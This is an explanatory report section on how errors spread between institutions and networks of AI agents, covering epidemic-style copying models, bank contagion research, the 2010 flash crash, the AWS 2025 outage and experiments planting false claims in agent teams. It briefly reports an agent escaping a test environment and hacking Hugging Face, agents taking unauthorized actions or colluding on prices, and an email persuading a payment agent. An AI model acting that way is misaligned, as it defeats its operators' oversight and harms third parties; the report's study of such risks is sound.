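Now suppose the institutions exchange reports ten times a day, but people still take just as long to find mistakes, so the institutions still correct half of the errors per day. The correction rate per exchange, *d*, satisfies (1 − *d*)¹⁰ = 0.5, which gives *d* ≈ 0.067. The growth factor per exchange is now 1 − 0.067 + 0.4 ≈ 1.33, which multiplies a rare error by about 18 over ten exchanges.

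Growth slows as the error becomes common, because fewer institutions are left to adopt it. If each institution starts with a 1% chance of holding the error, the full equation gives about 15% after one day and 68% after two. The chance levels off near 81%, where corrections balance new adoptions.

Errors would already grow at two exchanges a day, by a factor of about 1.11 per exchange. Institutions that had reported daily for years would have seen every such error fade, so they would have had no reason from experience to expect errors to grow when they reported twice a day. Keeping errors from growing at ten exchanges a day would require correcting 40% of them per exchange (*d* = 0.4), or 99.4% a day instead of 50%.

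The example assumes that the chance of copying an error is fixed per exchange and the chance of correcting it is fixed per day. The first assumption is reasonable if each exchange leads to a new decision, as when a lender looks up a valuation for each application. It is not reasonable if an institution rereads an unchanged report, because a tenth reading is unlikely to persuade anyone whom the first nine did not. If the chance of copying were 0.1 per day however often the institutions exchanged reports, *b* would be 0.01 per exchange, the growth factor would be about 0.97, and the error would die out. The second assumption fails if software checks every exchange, because *d* would then no longer fall as exchanges speed up. The example therefore shows what happens when institutions read reports more often without checking them more often. The values of *b* and *d* are invented, and a real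 group of institutions could be on either side of the threshold.

The shape of the network also matters. This table applies the same *b* and the same daily correction to five institutions with different links.

| Who reads whom | *r* | Daily growth factor, one exchange a day | Daily growth factor, ten exchanges a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads the other four | 4 | 0.9 | 17.7 |
| Four exchange reports with a central one | 2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
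| Each reads one neighbour, in a ring | 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Each reads the one before it, in a chain | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Perrow's two conditions affect different parts of the formula. Tight coupling increases the number of exchanges before anyone corrects the error. Interactive complexity includes feedback loops, which raise *r*, and links that nobody knows about. Institutions that estimated *r* from the links they knew would therefore underestimate it.

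### Where the formula misleads

According to the last row of the table, an error in a chain always fades, however readily institutions copy it, but it can travel the whole length of the chain first. The eigenvalue describes only long-run behaviour. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a codeword planted in a one-way chain of five AI agents reached 92% coverage by the last round. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) describes how, in some networks with one-way links, a small disturbance can grow strongly for a time even though the system is stable and will eventually return to normal.

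A chain is also in trouble if the source of the error keeps producing it, as MiDAS did with its fraud findings. Suppose that the first institution in a chain of five never corrects its mistake, and that the others copy and correct as before. The error settles at the level where new adoptions equal corrections at each link. If *s* is the share of the time that one institution holds the error, the share for the next one is

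*b* × *s* / (*d* + *b* × *s*).

With one exchange a day, the second institution holds the error about 17% of the time and the fifth about 0.1%. With ten exchanges a day, the figures are about 60% and 38%. Faster exchange therefore carries errors much further down a chain too, although *r* is 0 in both cases. An error can spread without a loop while its source is active, but it needs a loop to sustain itself once the source has stopped.

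The formula can also overestimate how easily an error spreads. It treats the institutions' chances of holding the error as independent, but institutions that read one another tend to hold it at the same time, so some of the copying reaches institutions that already have it. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) shows that the true threshold for *b*/*d* may be higher than 1/*r* but never lower, including in networks with one-way links. *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi, 2016) notes that it is higher in a network built around a single centre, for example. So a small error will die out quickly once its source has stopped if *b* × *r* is below *d*, and it may fail to take off even if *b* × *r* is above *d*.

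Luck also affects whether an error spreads when there are only a few institutions. In the example with ten exchanges a day, an error that starts in one institution has about an 11% chance of being dropped there before any of the other four copies it.

### What models of bank failure add

Well before AI agents, economists were studying a similar problem, in which one bank's failure brings down others. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) models banks that lend to one another. When a bank fails, its lenders lose what they lent to it. Each bank has slack in the form of a capital buffer, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, and it fails when its losses use up that buffer.

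Their main simulation has 1,000 banks. Each has lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal shares, and has a buffer worth 4% of its assets. A bank that has lent to four others loses 5% of its assets if one of them fails, so it fails too. A bank that has lent to eight others loses only 2.5% and survives, but a second failure among its borrowers would bring its losses to 5% and make it fail. Each additional borrower therefore exposes a bank to one more possible failure, but reduces its loss from any single failure.

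Gai and Kapadia generated 1,000 random networks for each average number of links, made one randomly chosen bank fail in each, and counted the cases in which more than 5% of banks failed. With very few links, failures could not spread far. The chance of a widespread failure was highest, at about 80%, when banks had three or four links on average. With more than eight links, widespread failure occurred in at most five of 1,000 networks, but every bank failed each time. Because of this pattern, which they call "robust-yet-fragile", a long run of shocks that did not spread is weak evidence about whether the next one will. In the version the Bank of England published, Gai and Kapadia (2010) applied this to the financial system, saying that people should not have taken its record before 2007 as a reliable guide.

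When Gai and Kapadia reduced the starting buffer, failures spread more often and across a wider range of networks, and the risk rose very quickly near a critical level. They also let failing banks sell their assets, which lowered the value of the same assets at other banks. This made the failures more extensive, even among banks that had not lent to one another. According to their review, simulations based on lending between real banks found limited scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands.

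In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) model banks that owe one another money. Each bank has some money left after paying outside creditors, such as depositors. When the banks owe one another enough for failures to spread, dense links between them stop helping once a shock to one bank exceeds the total left over across all the banks.

Suppose ten banks each have $1 million to spare, so the critical size is $10 million. If every bank has lent equally to all the others and one loses $9 million, the others can absorb what reaches them and only that bank fails. If it loses $11 million, all ten fail. Now suppose the banks are split into two separate groups of five. Either loss exceeds one group's $5 million, so five banks fail in both cases, and the other five survive because they have no link to the failed banks. This is worse than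 the dense network at $9 million and better at $11 million. The loss beyond the group's $5 million falls on the failed banks' depositors and other outside creditors.

Acemoglu and colleagues also show that this result depends on debt being all-or-nothing, in that a bank that can pay in full passes on no losses, while one that cannot passes on large ones. If effects between institutions were proportional, good and bad shocks would cancel out, and a ring would be as stable as a dense network in which every bank owed and lent the same amount. For the same reason, they warn against identifying dangerous banks by standard measures of importance, including one based on the eigenvector that goes with *r*. The warning seems relevant to institutions that act on cut-offs. If a lender rejects everyone with a score below 600, an error that lowers a score from 700 to 650 has no effect on its decision,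 but one that lowers a score from 610 to 590 leads to a rejection.

A third kind of model describes networks that need each other to work. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, give the example of power stations that depend on computers for control, while the computers depend on the stations for electricity. In their model, each node in one network depends on a partner node in the other, and a node works only if its partner works and it belongs to its own network's main connected cluster. When some nodes fail in the first network, their partners in the second fail too. This cuts other nodes off from the second network's main cluster, so their partners in the first network fail, and so on.

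In models of random networks, two interdependent networks need an average of about 2.45 links per node to hold together at all, compared with 1 for a single network. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a main cluster until about 75% of its nodes have failed, while two interdependent networks suddenly lose theirs at about 39%. Just before that point, about 31% of the nodes are still working together, and just after it practically none are. According to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), this abruptness is the main difference from single networks, which break up gradually.

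Well-connected nodes also lose their value as a safeguard when networks depend on each other. They usually hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, because most failures hit less connected nodes. With two interdependent networks, a well-connected node in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it, as a large bank could if it depended on a small data supplier.

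### Losses are shared out, but errors are copied

These models do not apply directly to wrong numbers. If a bank owes four others $4 million in equal shares and cannot pay anything, each loses $1 million, and dividing the same debt among more lenders would reduce each one's loss. If four banks use a valuation that is wrong by 8%, each is wrong by the full 8%, however many others use it. Dense links bring a benefit in the bank models, at least for small shocks, but that benefit is missing when institutions simply copy a figure. In the copying formula, a new link can raise *r* or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

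If institutions average their sources instead of choosing one, the total error does not grow as it spreads. Suppose each of five institutions replaces its own figure with the average of the other four, and one of them is wrong by 8%. The other four are then each wrong by 2%, which adds up to the original 8%. Further rounds spread the error without increasing the total, so any correction shrinks it, however often the institutions exchange figures. Averaging does not work for a label such as "committed fraud", which an institution either accepts or rejects. It also gives little protection if the other sources got their figures from the one that is wrong.

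The model of interdependent networks describes a missing input better than a wrong one. A power station without its control computer stops working. A bank whose valuation service goes offline can see that the valuation is missing and stop lending until the service returns. If the service returns a wrong valuation instead, the bank keeps lending because it has no reason to stop.

Bank models also have no equivalent of the correction rate. A bank's buffer protects it by absorbing any loss below a certain size, however quickly the loss arrives. In the copying model, a small error is no easier to stop than a large one, and it may be harder because people are less likely to notice it. A lender's cut-off or an auditor's tolerance can act as a buffer if it ignores small differences. For other errors, the outcome depends on how many times institutions copy the error before somebody corrects it.

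## Does automation tighten coupling and add unplanned interactions?

Automation can copy errors faster and also correct them faster. A program can tighten coupling by acting on a number within seconds of receiving it, and it can add interactive complexity by connecting institutions in ways that their staff do not know about. Programs can also hold work back, check it and keep a record of it. The best-documented failures, in a financial market and at a cloud-computing company, involve ordinary software that followed fixed rules. For AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight, most of the evidence consists of warnings from regulators.

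### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), jointly investigated and concluded that one investor's sale had triggered the crash, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. To protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned, the investor set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. It could have sold them as a single block, used a broker, or had someone manage the sale by hand, but it used a program that sent orders to the market at 9% of the previous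 minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. This is usually reasonable, because one more seller makes little difference when many people are trading. A person managing the sale could also have watched the price and stopped when it dropped, but the program had no rule about price.

However, volume counts how often contracts change hands, so it can rise even when nobody wants to keep them. The regulators' final report, listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, describes how this happened. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought from the sell program and quickly resold, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the sell program sold faster even though lasting demand for the contracts had not increased.

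A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop can be. Suppose that everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within a minute, counting the first sale. Then

next minute's volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × *n* × this minute's volume,

which settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*n*). If nobody resells, *n* is 1, the volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If *n* is 5, the volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640 a minute, two-thirds more. If *n* is 12, then 0.09*n* is greater than 1 and the volume never settles. The selling accelerates until the traders stop reselling or the program runs out of contracts.

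Those numbers are invented, but the reported ones show roughly how busy the market was. According to FOW, the regulators' preliminary findings highlighted a firm that only sold between 2.32 pm and 2.51 pm. Selling 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes means selling 3,750 a minute. If that was 9% of the volume, the market was trading about 42,000 contracts a minute. Volume was the program's only measure of whether conditions were good for selling, and it was very high.

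The fall then spread to other markets. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that arbitrageurs moved to other trading venues and that there was widespread disruption within minutes. Arbitrageurs profit from price differences between markets, so when the futures became cheap compared with the shares, they could buy the futures and sell the shares, which pushed the shares down too. Such trades normally keep prices consistent, but here they passed on a price that a faulty proxy had helped to produce. Other firms protected themselves by withdrawing from trading. According to an outline of the final report in Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, so few orders remained that some shares and exchange-traded funds traded at absurd prices.

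The fall ended when the exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. That is hardly enough time for a person to find out what is happening, but it interrupted the resale loop and let buyers return. Once the loop had stopped, the market absorbed the sell program's remaining contracts and prices recovered, which suggests that the speed of the reactions caused much of the damage.

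Automation's share of the blame for the crash is less clear. Chilton said there was no single culprit. Bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day, and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the program started. Selling over $4 billion of futures by hand that afternoon might also have moved the price a long way. Software also imposed the pause, and the recovery was as automated as the fall.

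### Bank runs in minutes

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar danger in retail banking in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. Barr said that an AI agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move the money immediately, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could develop in minutes, before the bank could raise enough cash or regulators could intervene.

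Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and $10 million in cash, and can raise another $5 million an hour by borrowing or selling bonds. Customers who hold 40% of the deposits decide to withdraw their money. If they do so over 16 hours, the bank pays out $2.5 million an hour and never needs to use its cash. If their agents withdraw the same $40 million in ten minutes, the bank can come up with less than $11 million in that time.

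A wrong number could start such a run. If the agents act on a mistaken sign of trouble, the bank may have to sell bonds quickly at a loss, which can leave it in real trouble. The mistaken sign would then seem correct, like the low credit score in the earlier example that led to the default it predicted. Barr's warning was about speed and does not depend on the agents being mistaken.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, cites technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons that agents may not soon sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks. Most people do not move their savings for a slightly better rate, or at the first rumour. This inertia gives banks slack that nobody designed. But an agent that watches interest rates all day is useful to its owner because it lacks this inertia. The objection is therefore strong while few people use such agents,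 but would weaken if they became common.

Barr said large banks report that AI assistants are trying to carry out operations in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot confirm whether an assistant is genuine or whether the customer agreed. Infobae notes that he named no banks, gave no number of incidents, and was speaking for himself and not for the Federal Reserve's board. These are attempted transactions, not bank runs. He asked for strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and explicit confirmation that the customer consents to each action. If customers have to give that consent in person each time, some of the old delay would return.

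He also warned that many traders might use similar AI models and react to news in the same way at once. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) adds that he was thinking of a small group of models trained on overlapping data. This would begin as a common-mode failure, because the traders would all sell even if they could not see one another's trades. In the flash crash, by contrast, programs with different rules reacted to one another. The two can combine when other programs react to a price drop caused by a shared mistake.

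The state of the market when this happens would matter too, as it did in 2010. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned in August that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction. Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which sets international standards for financial regulation. According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report cited AI as a salient risk. But the worries the article lists are about cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI companies' earnings, so this general concern about AI is not evidence for Barr's particular scenario.

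CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the FSB's June 2026 draft guidance on AI said the risks of agents inside financial firms could "materialise at great speed". An agent could take unauthorized or illegal actions, leak data or disrupt connected systems, and staff might not know about it or be able to step in quickly. In Perrow's terms, unnoticed disruption across connected systems reflects interactive complexity, and the lack of time to step in reflects tight coupling. The draft proposed that firms require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size.

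The final version, published on 15 October 2026, went further, saying that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses and that firms should set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now says that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for coupling because a manager who knows roughly how an employee will misunderstand an instruction can put a check in the right place, which is harder with an agent whose mistakes are unfamiliar. The guidance is not binding, and it describes what could happen without counting how often it has.

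### The AWS outage of October 2025

A clear recent case of unplanned interaction between automated processes occurred at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which many other companies use to run their services. On the night of 19 October 2025, part of its operation in northern Virginia stopped working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a single record in DNS, the system that translates names, such as web addresses, into the numeric addresses of machines. The record belonged to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

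AWS had automated updates to these records. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic, and programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. For resilience, AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, but the failure required only two of them.

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
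2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the first Enactor's plan, which was now in use, and so left the record empty.

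The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

This comes close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. Checking the plan, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans were each sensible, and AWS calls the interaction between them unlikely. Like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, the first Enactor's check was accurate but misleading. It showed that the plan had been newer when the Enactor started, but the Enactor used that result after it was out of date.

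The coupling was also tight. Every system that tried to make a new connection to DynamoDB through that address began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 am and restored the records by 2:25 am, but the disruption lasted almost twelve more hours, until 2:20 pm. Most of it came from how other automated systems responded to the first two and a half hours.

One of these systems manages the physical servers behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. It keeps a lease on each server, renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB, and can start new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. While DynamoDB was unavailable, the leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the manager had to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out before they finished. The retries added more work to the queue, and the system stopped making progress.

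Suppose a manager handles 100 queued requests a minute and each request expires after five minutes. If 400 are waiting, the last one waits four minutes and succeeds. If 2,000 are waiting, the manager handles the first 500 in time, but the rest expire before it reaches them. If each expired request goes back into the queue, the manager then spends all its time on expired requests. It would work well with a shorter queue, but it cannot shorten the queue by itself.

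AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other steps, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the managers, which emptied their queues. The leases were back by 5:28 am. The program that sends network settings to new virtual machines then developed a backlog too, so those machines started without working connections.

These half-ready machines then caused false failures in the health checks for AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines. A separate system regularly tests each machine and takes any that fails out of service. Because the new machines' network settings had not yet arrived, healthy equipment sometimes failed a test, left service, then passed the next test and came back. This constant switching increased the load on the checking system and slowed it down. The delays triggered another automatic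 response, which removed capacity across whole groups of data centres and left some applications with too few machines to handle their traffic. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off this automatic response, and the healthy machines returned to service.

A health check is a proxy for whether a machine works. Here the proxy was wrong, and the programs that relied on it made the shortage worse by following their rules. This was a small cascading metric failure, limited to one company and lasting hours.

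Most of the outage involved missing information rather than wrong information, since an empty record makes a connection fail visibly. AWS's customer support system, however, received wrong information. It switched to another region as intended, and AWS had designed it to bypass a program that supplies account data if that program's responses failed. But the program sent invalid responses, which the support system relied on, and legitimate customers were locked out.

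The outage also exposed dependencies between AWS regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of the database service Redshift in every region could not run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift was looking up users' group memberships through a service in northern Virginia. AWS describes this dependency as a defect. The messaging service Signal was also down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. If several companies fail because they all depend on AWS, that is a common-mode failure among them, even though the failure inside AWS was a cascade. EconoTimes reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, has listed the concentration of technology providers among the risks to financial stability.

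### What AI agents add to complexity

AWS's programs followed rules that its engineers could read, and the flaw still went unnoticed until the timing happened to expose it. An AI agent is harder to predict even on its own. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) distinguish deterministic agents, such as a heating controller, from probabilistic ones, whose actions depend on too many internal and external factors for anyone to predict. They define emergent behaviour as system behaviour that arises from the interaction of components and cannot be deduced from the components themselves. This is close to Perrow's idea of a complex interaction, though he put more weight on what operators can see and understand in time.

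Darius and colleagues explore two scenarios. In one, AI agents trading electricity in a smart grid may all follow the same signals or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. According to Infobae, Barr cited research on a similar problem, in which some self-learning algorithms can come to collude or manipulate prices without anyone telling them to. In the other scenario, agents in a social welfare system end up scoring people, although nobody set up a scoring system. This is closer to a metric failure, because the score is a new proxy that nobody may think to check. The scenarios show how such failures could arise but do not estimate their probability.

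An agent can also acquire new connections after an institution has approved it. According to the FSB's final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), what agents do can change over time, especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts. A bank could review an agent that reads customers' emails, and later give it a tool that makes payments. Both decisions may be reasonable, but the original review would not have covered an email that persuades the agent to pay someone. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* recommends that firms keep a central inventory of the AI they use. This should help inside the firm, but it cannot show a link that runs through another institution, such as a supplier whose own agent has started to read the firm's reports.

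CNA mentions a July 2026 incident that has added to policymakers' concern, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident is direct evidence that agents can connect organizations in ways their operators did not intend. However, it was an intrusion, and no false number passed from one institution to another.

### How software can loosen coupling

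The AWS outage also provides good evidence that automation can loosen coupling. Virtual machines already running when it began stayed healthy throughout because AWS had separated running a machine from starting one. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia fell behind. When AWS was short of capacity for Lambda, its service for running small programs on request, it delayed background jobs to prioritize requests with somebody waiting for an answer, then worked through the backlog that afternoon. In all these cases, software found a substitute or delayed less urgent work, as Perrow expected people to do in a loosely coupled system.

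Software can also find substitutes faster than people. In Perrow's university example, a dean needs time to find a substitute teacher, whereas a program can send a request to another region almost at once if somebody has already built a copy there. This slack costs money, and designers have to provide the right kind in advance. The delay before customers' computers notice a DNS change can shield them from a brief mistake, but it prolonged the October 2025 outage because some customers could not reconnect until their saved copies of the record expired, which took up to 15 minutes.

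Limiting incoming work helped the server managers recover, but people decided when to start and stop it. The health checks acted automatically and removed working machines. AWS said afterwards that it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and base its limits on incoming work on queue length. It also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the flaw. These changes slow or stop automation that had run too fast.

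Programs can record what they do, which makes it easier to find out afterwards what went wrong. AWS reconstructed a rare sequence of events between two programs and reported minute by minute when the various services failed. It promises to publish a summary of the causes and its response after every major failure, and to keep each one available for at least five years. The operators at Three Mile Island had no comparable account of the nearly identical event at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. But publishing an explanation does not remove the underlying dependence. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* had already described an earlier failure of DynamoDB in AWS's US-East region that also affected other services.

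Records of what AI agents did are likely to be less useful than records of what AWS's Enactors did. An engineer who knows the Enactors' rules and the timing of events can work out why each step happened. A log of an agent's actions shows what it did, but there may be no readable rule that explains why. CNA quotes Barr as saying that developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". If a model may respond differently to the same input, rerunning the case may not reproduce the error. An institution can still compare the log with the action it wanted, which may be enough to correct a wrong number if somebody checks before others use it.

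### How much institutions have handed over

The effect of AI agents on coupling depends partly on how many decisions institutions let them make. CNA's report on the FSB's June draft cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents. Of all respondents from the sector, 29% were only running pilots and 23% had gone further. Financial firms were already using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

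Most of that work stays inside one firm, where a mistake has to pass through someone else's decision before it reaches another institution. Mistakes in fraud detection can reach other institutions more easily. If a bank's agent wrongly blocks a payment, the business expecting the money may record the customer as a late payer, much as employers and lenders in Michigan relied on the state's false findings of fraud. That risk depends on whether the agent can block the payment itself or only refer it to a person, and the survey figure covers both arrangements.

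PYMNTS's own research points the same way. It found that 95% of large financial services firms had widely deployed or embedded newer AI tools in their data and technology processes, but only 25% had done so for managing APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. The API figure is the closest of these to a measure of coupling, because numbers usually move between systems through APIs when no person transfers them. Even so, many APIs connect systems within a single company. Thirty percent of the firms named the quality and fragmentation of their data as the main obstacle to using more AI. Fragmented data is expensive and annoying, but it also makes it harder for an error in one system to reach the others, so firms that fix the fragmentation will lose that protection.

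Surveys of this kind cover only the agents that institutions have chosen to use, so they miss agents from outside. The assistants in Barr's speech were acting for customers, or claiming to, and the banks were trying to work out who had sent them. He expects the problem to become more urgent as people let assistants shop for them. A bank with no agents of its own may still receive many of its instructions from other people's agents.

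## What do experiments with networks of AI agents show?

Researchers have studied how AI agents treat one another's mistakes by building small teams of agents, introducing an error and tracking what happened to it. The agents readily passed on claims they had little means of checking. There is weaker evidence that they corrected mistakes about subjects they already knew. Both results are direct evidence about programs that read one another's messages, but only indirect evidence about institutions.

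### How far a planted claim travels

Xie and colleagues, whose formula compares copying with correction, planted a false claim in six open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. They wrote the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, into the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the agent mentioned it only to reject it.

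In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% had, with a lot of variation between runs. All six teams included a reviewer, which made little difference. In LangChain, for example, the reviewer saw only what the agents before it had written. Such a reviewer can notice contradictions between messages, but it won't find any if the messages all rest on the same false notice.

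How fast the claim spread depended on which agents read which others. In teams that worked as a chain, it moved one agent at a time. In LangGraph, where a supervisor hands out the work, it had reached most of the team by the second step. In AutoGen and CAMEL, where all the agents read a shared conversation, it took at most three steps.

How far a claim spread also depended on which agent started with it. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a claim that started with the supervisor reached the whole team. When it started with a worker, the final rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One worker is 25% of a four-agent team, so if these rates are shares of agents, the claim often didn't appear even in the output of the worker that started with it. The supervisor therefore filtered out most of the workers' errors while spreading its own to the whole team. A credit bureau may have a similar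 position among lenders, since a false figure in its files reaches everyone who reads them, while one lender's false figure might stay in its own books.

This experiment measures how readily agents accept a claim and gives less evidence about whether they can correct one. Developers build agents to follow their instructions, and the notice was in the instructions, so the other agents probably had little reason to suspect that it was out of date. But many institutions are in the same position. The lenders and employers who saw Michigan's fraud findings could not easily check them either.

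### Copying and correction rates

Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates in their formula with a simpler test. They gave one of five agents a meaningless random codeword, let the agents exchange messages for five rounds, and repeated this 20 times for each network shape. They then chose the values of *b*, the chance of picking up the codeword from each source that has it, and *d*, the correction rate, that best fit the average spread.

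| Who reads whom | *b* | *d* | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents exchange messages with a central one | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Each reads the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| The same chain, with some links running both ways | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Each reads the other four | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The measured copying rates are several times higher than the 0.1 in the invented example of five institutions, and the correction rates are close to zero. Five agents around a centre have an *r* of 2, so *b* × *r* is 1.34. Five agents that all read one another have an *r* of 4, so *b* × *r* is 1.48. Both products are far above the threshold.

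The low correction rates call for some caution. A codeword cannot be false, so no agent had a reason to remove it, and the test was unlikely to find much correction. It shows what happens to text that no agent questions, which is the worst case for a wrong number and perhaps a common one.

The copying rates also cast some doubt on the formula. Under the formula, *b* should stay the same when the agents' links change, but the fitted value fell from 0.92 when each agent had one source to 0.37 when it had four. Four independent chances of 0.37 give an 84% chance that at least one succeeds, which is close to the 92% for a single source in the chain. One explanation is that an agent decides roughly once per round whether to repeat what it has read, however many sources repeat it. If so, extra links speed up the spread less than the formula predicts for a fixed *b*. The exact values deserve little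 weight, since Xie and colleagues fitted two rates to only four points on each average curve.

They also argue that an error becomes harder to reverse the longer a team has worked with it, because later work builds on it. That is plausible, but their experiment does not test it. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and counted the rounds of contaminated work up to that point, which came to 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. This count would rise with time even if the error were just as easy to remove at step 6 as at step 2.

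One remedy is a layer of software that sits between the agents, splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. In tests with planted errors, it kept the error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked.

### Do later agents correct earlier ones?

Agents do not always copy what they read. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked the mistakes that language models make on their own, planting none in the main experiment. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and everything the previous agents had written, then wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into single claims, compared these with reference facts, and used a language model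 as a second judge. They combined the two checks into a score from 0 to 1 for each answer, with higher scores meaning more unsupported or false content.

The score fell along the chain, from 0.413 to 0.345 with two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 with three. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual claims between one agent's answer and the next. Across all handoffs, the next agent corrected or weakened 54.6% of the claims and made only 7.3% worse.

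However, part of the improvement came from agents saying less. Deletions and overcorrections, in which an agent dropped or distorted correct material, accounted for 15.2% of the claims. In the three-agent chains, the share of facts that agreed with the references fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, even as the error score improved. In a report that somebody else will act on, a missing figure is usually safer than a wrong one, but the reader still loses information.

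A larger problem is that each model seems to have always held the same position in the chain, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the model. The three models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. LLaMA's average error score over the whole study was 0.272413, exactly the score of the third agent in the three-agent chains. GPT-5.3's average was 0.417564, exactly the average of the first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain. These matches only make sense if GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA always went last. The score may have fallen because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims in any position, not because it corrected the other agents.

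The study's baselines suggest that revision accounted for some of the fall. A single agent answering once scored 0.418, and a single model revising its own answer scored 0.371. If both baselines used the same model, revision alone reduced the score by 0.047, compared with a drop of 0.150 over the three-agent chain. To separate the two effects, Jamshidi and colleagues would have to run the same chains with the models in every order.

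Even if later agents did correct earlier ones, they could check claims against their training, which the agents in the framework tests could not. A model that has read thousands of pages about photosynthesis can recognize a false statement about it, but it cannot know from its training whether a company's data source moved last month. The correction rate in the formula may therefore depend less on how careful an agent is than on whether it can check a claim independently. Numbers that pass between institutions tend to be hard to check from general knowledge. For example, a bank uses a valuation service because it does not already know what a warehouse is worth.

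### What "17.2 times" measures

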